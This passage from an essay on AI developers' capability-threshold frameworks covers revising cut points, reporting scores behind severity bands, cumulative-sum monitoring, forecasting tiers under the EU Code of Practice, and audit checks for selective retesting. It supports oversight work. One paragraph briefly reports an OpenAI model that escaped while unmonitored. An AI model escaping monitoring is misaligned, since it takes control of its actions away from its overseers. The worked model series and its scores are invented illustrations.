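A developer can have good reasons to revise a scheme. It may learn that a test measures the wrong thing, that a safeguard does not work or that two capabilities are dangerous only in combination. It may also revise the scheme because a model has reached a cut point and the response has become expensive. The announcements can sound identical, so outsiders need other evidence to separate them:

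- **Timing.** A reason that the developer wrote down before it tested the model is more convincing than one that appears with the results.
- **Direction.** New knowledge should sometimes make rules stricter and sometimes looser. Pressure from costs should nearly always make them looser.
- **Other models.** If the reason is sound, the developer should be willing to apply the new rule to earlier models and publish any ratings that change.
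- **Independence from the score.** A flaw in a test is a reason to replace it whether the latest model passed or failed.

A single revision is weak evidence of whether knowledge or cost is driving changes to the rules. Suppose that revisions based on knowledge loosen the rules half the time, while revisions driven by cost do so 90% of the time. One loosening would then multiply the odds in favor of the cost explanation by only 1.8. Four in a row would multiply them by about ten, if the revisions were independent.

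OpenAI made its August revision both because a model had come close to the highest cut point and because the company had learned from the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. This was new knowledge about a safeguard, and the immediate changes made the rules stricter, so a revision can respond directly to a cut point without being an attempt to escape it. The rewritten framework will be a better test of whether OpenAI is trying to escape the cut point, especially if it changes the definition of Critical or the duty to halt development.

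The clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex looks worse on timing, because OpenAI published it with the model, and on direction, because it narrowed a duty. A dated internal document from 2025 containing the same interpretation would largely remove the suspicion, as would evidence that OpenAI measured long-range autonomy against a fixed standard before deciding which safeguards the model needed.

Anthropic's dropped pledge is harder to classify. The company could point to real lessons, including that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. But the change loosened a commitment in the same month that Anthropic struggled to rule out its research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, and it made the company's conduct depend on its competitors. Neither fact proves that the threshold caused the change. Drafts from before the Opus 4.6 tests would help establish the order of events. If Anthropic later made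 the policy stricter to its own disadvantage, that would count against the less charitable explanation.

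## Reporting and checking a banded scheme

If developers kept a dated public record of scores, cut points and test versions, outsiders could settle many disputes about changed rules, and readers could undo much of the distortion that bands cause. Keeping the record would take little extra work, because developers already need most of the entries to assign bands.

### A report that keeps the measurement

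A developer can publish a band and still preserve the measurement by reporting the figures behind the band. The table shows these figures for model 6 of the worked series, assuming that the test and cut points have stayed the same since model 1 and that a new model comes out every three months.

| Entry | Model 6 |
|---|---|
| Band and response | High: safeguards before release |
| Score | 79 of 100 tasks |
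| 95% interval | 70 to 86 |
| Distance to the cut points | 1 task below Critical, 29 above the start of High |
| Change since model 5 | +27 (95% interval about 14 to 40) |
| Cumulative sum of gains | 22, with an alarm level of 15 |
| Test | Version 1, one attempt per task, one run |
| Cut points | Version 1, no earlier results re-rated |
| Forecast | Critical at the next release, in three months |

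A report with only the label would include only the first row. The interval extends well into Critical, and a model with a true rate of 79% would score 80 or more on a new set of 100 tasks about 46% of the time. The change of 27 points is a reason not to assume that model 6 is much like model 5. Both intervals cover only chance variation in the test, so the report also needs to describe the harness and the rule for scoring cheating.

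When thresholds are defined in words, a developer can't report a single distance to the next cut point. It can instead list each test result beside the indicative threshold it set beforehand, and mark which parts of the next band's definition the model has met. It should also state whether the band is a finding or a precaution. In Astra's case, readers could have seen from such a list which of the two conditions for Critical the model had met.

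When a cut point moves, the developer should apply the new one to every earlier score and publish the old and new bands side by side. Suppose the owner of the invented scheme lowers the start of Critical from 80 to 75 after model 7. Model 6 is High under the old rules and Critical under the new ones. Readers need the old band to understand why the developer trained model 7 without the safeguards that Critical requires, and the new band to follow the trend across models.

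When a test is revised, the developer should run at least two models on both the old and new versions. If model 5 scores 52 on the old version and 38 on the new one, while model 7 scores 81 and 74, the new version lowers one score by 14 points and the other by 7. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not convert old scores into new ones, so the developer should publish both sets.

#### What European regulators receive

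Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have to give regulators much of this information. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on large-scale risks, requires them to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The report must contain all test results relevant to those risks, explain how the developer scored them and compare scores across versions of the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers usually have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a version number and a list of changes.

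The public gets much less, because developers publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and it need contain only "high-level descriptions" of the results. The chapter also accepts a word such as "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate of risk. Developers may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal trade secrets, which is a good reason to withhold the test tasks but seldom the total score.

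### Detecting change between cut points

A developer can watch for fast progress inside a band with a *cumulative sum*, a method that the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954 for factory inspection. It adds up the amounts by which each gain exceeds a set allowance. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the latest gain and *k* is the allowance, the new sum is:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+g_i-k)$$

An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen level. With an allowance of 7 and an alarm level of 15, the worked series gives these results.

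| Model | Gain | Gain minus 7 | Cumulative sum | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | Moderate |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 | Moderate |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | Moderate |
| 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | High |
| 6 | 27 | 20 | 22 (alarm) | High |
| 7 | 2 | −5 | 17 | Critical |

The alarm sounds at model 6, while the label is still High. The sum remains above 15 at model 7 because it measures accumulated progress. The people running the chart usually investigate an alarm and then reset the sum to zero.

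The sum never drops below zero, so that slow periods can't offset a later jump. Without that rule, five gains of 2 points would take the sum to −25, and a jump of 27 points would then raise it only to −5.

The method is more useful for a run of moderate gains than for a single gain of 27, which anyone reading the table could spot without a formula. Three gains of 12 in a row would also bring the sum from 0 to 15. The method also works far from any cut point. A jump from 22 to 49 would leave a model in Moderate, well below an alert threshold of 70, but would set off this alarm.

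#### Choosing the allowance and the alarm level

The allowance is normally halfway between the usual gain and the gain that the developer wants to detect. In the method's statistical theory, each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the observation is if progress has sped up and how likely it is if progress has not. If gains have a normal distribution with a constant spread, that logarithm is proportional to the gain minus the midpoint. An allowance of 7 therefore suits a developer that expects 5 points per model and wants to detect a rise to 9.

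The first four gains in the worked series averaged 7.5, so a developer might treat that pace as normal and look for a doubling to 15. The allowance would then be 11.25. The sum would stay at zero until model 6, when it would reach 15.75 and still set off the alarm.

The alarm level depends on how many false alarms the developer will tolerate. *Grouped Data-Sequential Probability Ratio Tests and Cumulative Sum Control Charts* (Steiner, Geyer and Wesolowsky, 1996) gives an example from a factory that uses a chart to detect when the average size of its metal fasteners shifts by one standard deviation. At an alarm level of 76 on the chart's own scale, the chart would give a false alarm once in about 1,200 fasteners on average and would detect a real shift after 11.5 fasteners. Raising the level to 98 would reduce false alarms to one in about 5,650 fasteners and delay detection by only three.

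Suppose that in the worked series the true gain is 5 points per model and the tasks are independent. With an alarm level of 15, chance alone would set off the alarm for fewer than 2% of new models. With a level of 10, it could do so for up to about 10%. Any whole-number level from 6 to 22 would have first set off the alarm at model 6.

With an alarm level of 15, the alarm is slow to detect a small acceleration. A steady gain of 9 points per model would add only 2 to the sum each time, so the alarm would not sound until the eighth gain, after the score had risen by 72 points. Because scores are also capped at 100, a model that scores 81 can gain at most 19 more points. That would add 12 to the sum, so after a reset the alarm could not sound again on this test. The developer needs a harder test before scores get that high.

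The release schedule can also distort the sum. If the developer had reached 79 through three releases that gained 9 points each, the sum would have risen only from 2 to 8. A developer can prevent this by setting the allowance per month instead of per model. With 7 points allowed every three months, three such releases within the same three months would have raised the sum to 22, just as the single large release did.

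#### How much detection survives grouping

Factories often sort parts with a stepped gauge because this is quicker and cheaper than measuring each part exactly. Steiner and colleagues worked out how to run a cumulative sum on such grouped data. Each group's score is the logarithm of the ratio described above, and the chart adds up the scores.

The table compares grouped charts with one that uses exact measurements, for a normally distributed quantity whose average rises by one standard deviation. The middle columns give the average delay in detecting the shift when every chart has the same false-alarm rate, one in about 905 observations. The last column gives the average number of observations between false alarms when every chart detects the shift equally fast.

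| Groups | Observations needed to detect the shift | Extra delay | Observations between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.4 | 38% | 240 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 16% | 458 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 9% | 593 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 5% | 694 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 4% | 756 |
| Exact values | 10.4 | – | 905 |

Four well-placed groups therefore detect the shift almost as quickly as exact values do. The loss looks larger in the last column, where four groups produce about 1.5 times as many false alarms.

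These results depend on well-placed cut points. With four groups, the best three cut points for detecting a shift are about 0.03, 0.99 and 1.91 standard deviations above the normal average, where values become more common after the shift. The cut points that keep the most variance are at −0.98, 0 and 0.98, so the groups that best describe a set of values are not the best for detecting a change. Poor placement can make detection much slower. If a chart with two groups had its cut point three standard deviations above the normal average, only 2.3% of values would exceed it after the shift, and the first would take 44 observations to appear on average, about three times the whole delay with a well-placed cut point.

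AI severity bands differ from these groups because AI models keep improving, while a factory process is meant to stay constant. Models 5 and 6 have the same label, so no calculation that uses only the labels can detect the jump in score between them. A developer that won't publish scores could publish a band for each model's gain over the previous one, such as under 5, 5 to 9, 10 to 14, and 15 or more. Only Model 6 would be in the top band.

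The delays are also much longer for AI. A factory can measure ten fasteners in a few minutes, but a developer that releases four models a year would take 2.6 years to produce 10.4 observations and 3.6 years to produce 14.4. A chart of releases can therefore catch large jumps but not modest accelerations. Testing checkpoints regularly would supply observations faster, but successive checkpoints are similar, so each adds less evidence than a separate model would.

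### Forecasting the next band

A forecast of when a developer will reach the next band also shows movement within the current one. For example, models 5 and 6 were both labelled High. After model 5, the average gain was 7.5 points per release and Critical was 28 points away, so a simple projection would put it four releases, or a year, ahead. After model 6, Critical was one point away, and the projection would be the next release, in three months.

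The EU Code requires such forecasts. For each risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Under the European Commission's chapter, the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also use its best efforts to collect evidence for the forecast from models already on the market. At least one tier must lie beyond the model being assessed, so there is always a higher tier to forecast.

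METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has blanks for the chance of exceeding the current tier within a given number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Its example tier for cyberattacks is precise enough to forecast, because a model reaches it by having a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer whose best model can do two-hour challenges is two doublings away. If the developer thinks the length of challenge its models can do will most likely double every four months, but could double every three or every eight, it would forecast reaching the tier in about 8 months, with a range from 6 to 16.

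Forecasts are only as useful as the tiers they refer to, and developers choose their own tiers. A developer that sets its next tier very high can truthfully forecast that the tier is years away. The Code also leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts. A developer's model might therefore pass a tier internally before the Code applies to it.

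It is hard to judge a developer's accuracy from forecasts of a few rare events. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the date the developer reaches a tier should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles about 80% of the time, but a developer may reach only one or two tiers in several years. Outsiders could check a forecast at every release if the developer also predicted the next model's score.

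#### Combining forecasts from several developers

The Code lets developers draw on surveys and combined forecasts produced with other companies. Combining forecasts can average out individual errors, but only if everyone forecasts the same event. If one company's next tier is an eight-hour challenge and another's is a full attack on a hardened network, the average of their forecast dates has no clear meaning. Developers could solve this by forecasting a shared measure as well as their own tiers.

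They have a forum for agreeing on one. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary Code, while xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. The signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

At the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use models and how the models behave in practice could support risk assessments and supplement developers' pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Developers are supposed to use the same kind of information for their forecasts, so shared methods for collecting it would make the forecasts easier to combine.

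### An auditor's checks

An auditor with the scores can start by moving each cut point and recording which decisions change. The table gives the smallest move that would change each label in the worked series.

| Model | Score | Band | Smallest move | New band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Moderate | Start of Moderate up 3 | Low |
| 2 | 31 | Moderate | Start of Moderate up 12 | Low |
| 3 | 40 | Moderate | Start of High down 10 | High |
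| 4 | 48 | Moderate | Start of High down 2 | High |
| 5 | 52 | High | Start of High up 3 | Moderate |
| 6 | 79 | High | Start of Critical down 1 | Critical |
| 7 | 81 | Critical | Start of Critical up 2 | High |

A move of three points or less changes five labels but only four decisions, because neither Low nor Moderate requires a response. The developer therefore needs a good reason for starting Critical at 80 and not 79 or 82. The cut points aren't necessarily wrong, since any cut point will have some cases near it.

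The auditor should move each cut point across the full range its justification allows. For example, Anterola and colleagues' harm estimates imply a cut point for attacks on large companies anywhere between success rates of 1.7% and 17%. If a model's success rate is 10%, the auditor should report that the evidence doesn't settle which band the model belongs in.

#### Looking for bunching in the test log

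Too few AI models exist to detect bunching reliably in published scores, but an auditor can look at every test run, including those the developer didn't report. The auditor should mainly check whether the developer repeats tests that score just above a cut point as often as those that score just below it.

Comparing how often the developer repeated tests on each side of a cut point needs far fewer cases. Suppose the log contains ten results just above the cut point, of which the developer repeated eight, and ten just below it, of which it repeated one. If the developer had chosen which results to repeat regardless of side, eight or more of the nine repeats would fall above the cut point only about 0.3% of the time. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a policy of confirming every High result before acting on it. The auditor can then check whether that policy existed before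 the tests and whether the developer kept the lower score each time.

#### Comparing labels with scores over time

The auditor should also recalculate every label from the score and the rules in force at the time, then plot the labels and scores on one chart. Pairs of models deserve an explanation if they have very different scores but the same label, such as models 5 and 6, or similar scores but different labels, such as models 6 and 7.

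Where experts assign the bands, the auditor can also look for a model that scored higher than another but got a lower band. The experts may have been right, for instance because the higher score came from memorised answers. But they should have recorded the reason when they made the decision and applied the same reasoning to other models with the same problem.

An auditor could start with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and ask how much of the change in label came from the later model's better result on the cyber range and how much from OpenAI's inability to rule out High.

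### Whether more numbers weaken a commitment

A critic could argue that this reporting gives a developer more to bargain with, when a band is meant to bind the developer in advance. AI Frontiers praises the Code's tiers for limiting companies' discretion around the time of release. If model 7's report gives a score of 81 with an interval of 72 to 87, the developer can argue that the model is probably High after all and that the heavier duties should wait.

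The danger is real, but the developer has these numbers whether or not it publishes them. If it withholds them, it can still make trade-offs in private, and outsiders can't see what it gave up. Labels without numbers haven't prevented disputes either, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards shows.

A scheme can keep its commitment firm by having only one rule set the minimum response. In the invented scheme, a score of 80 or more means Critical, whatever the interval. The other figures can add duties but never remove them. For example, a cumulative sum above 15 might require an investigation, but a sum of zero would not exempt a model that scored 81 from the Critical response. A developer that thinks the interval should count can write that into the rule before the next test. The almost automatic penalty in Basel's red zone works this way.

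A scheme can have too many alarms. If a developer tracks five independent figures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or managers may pick whichever figure supports the decision they want. The developer should choose a short list of figures in advance, state what each one can trigger, and publish all of them every time it reports.
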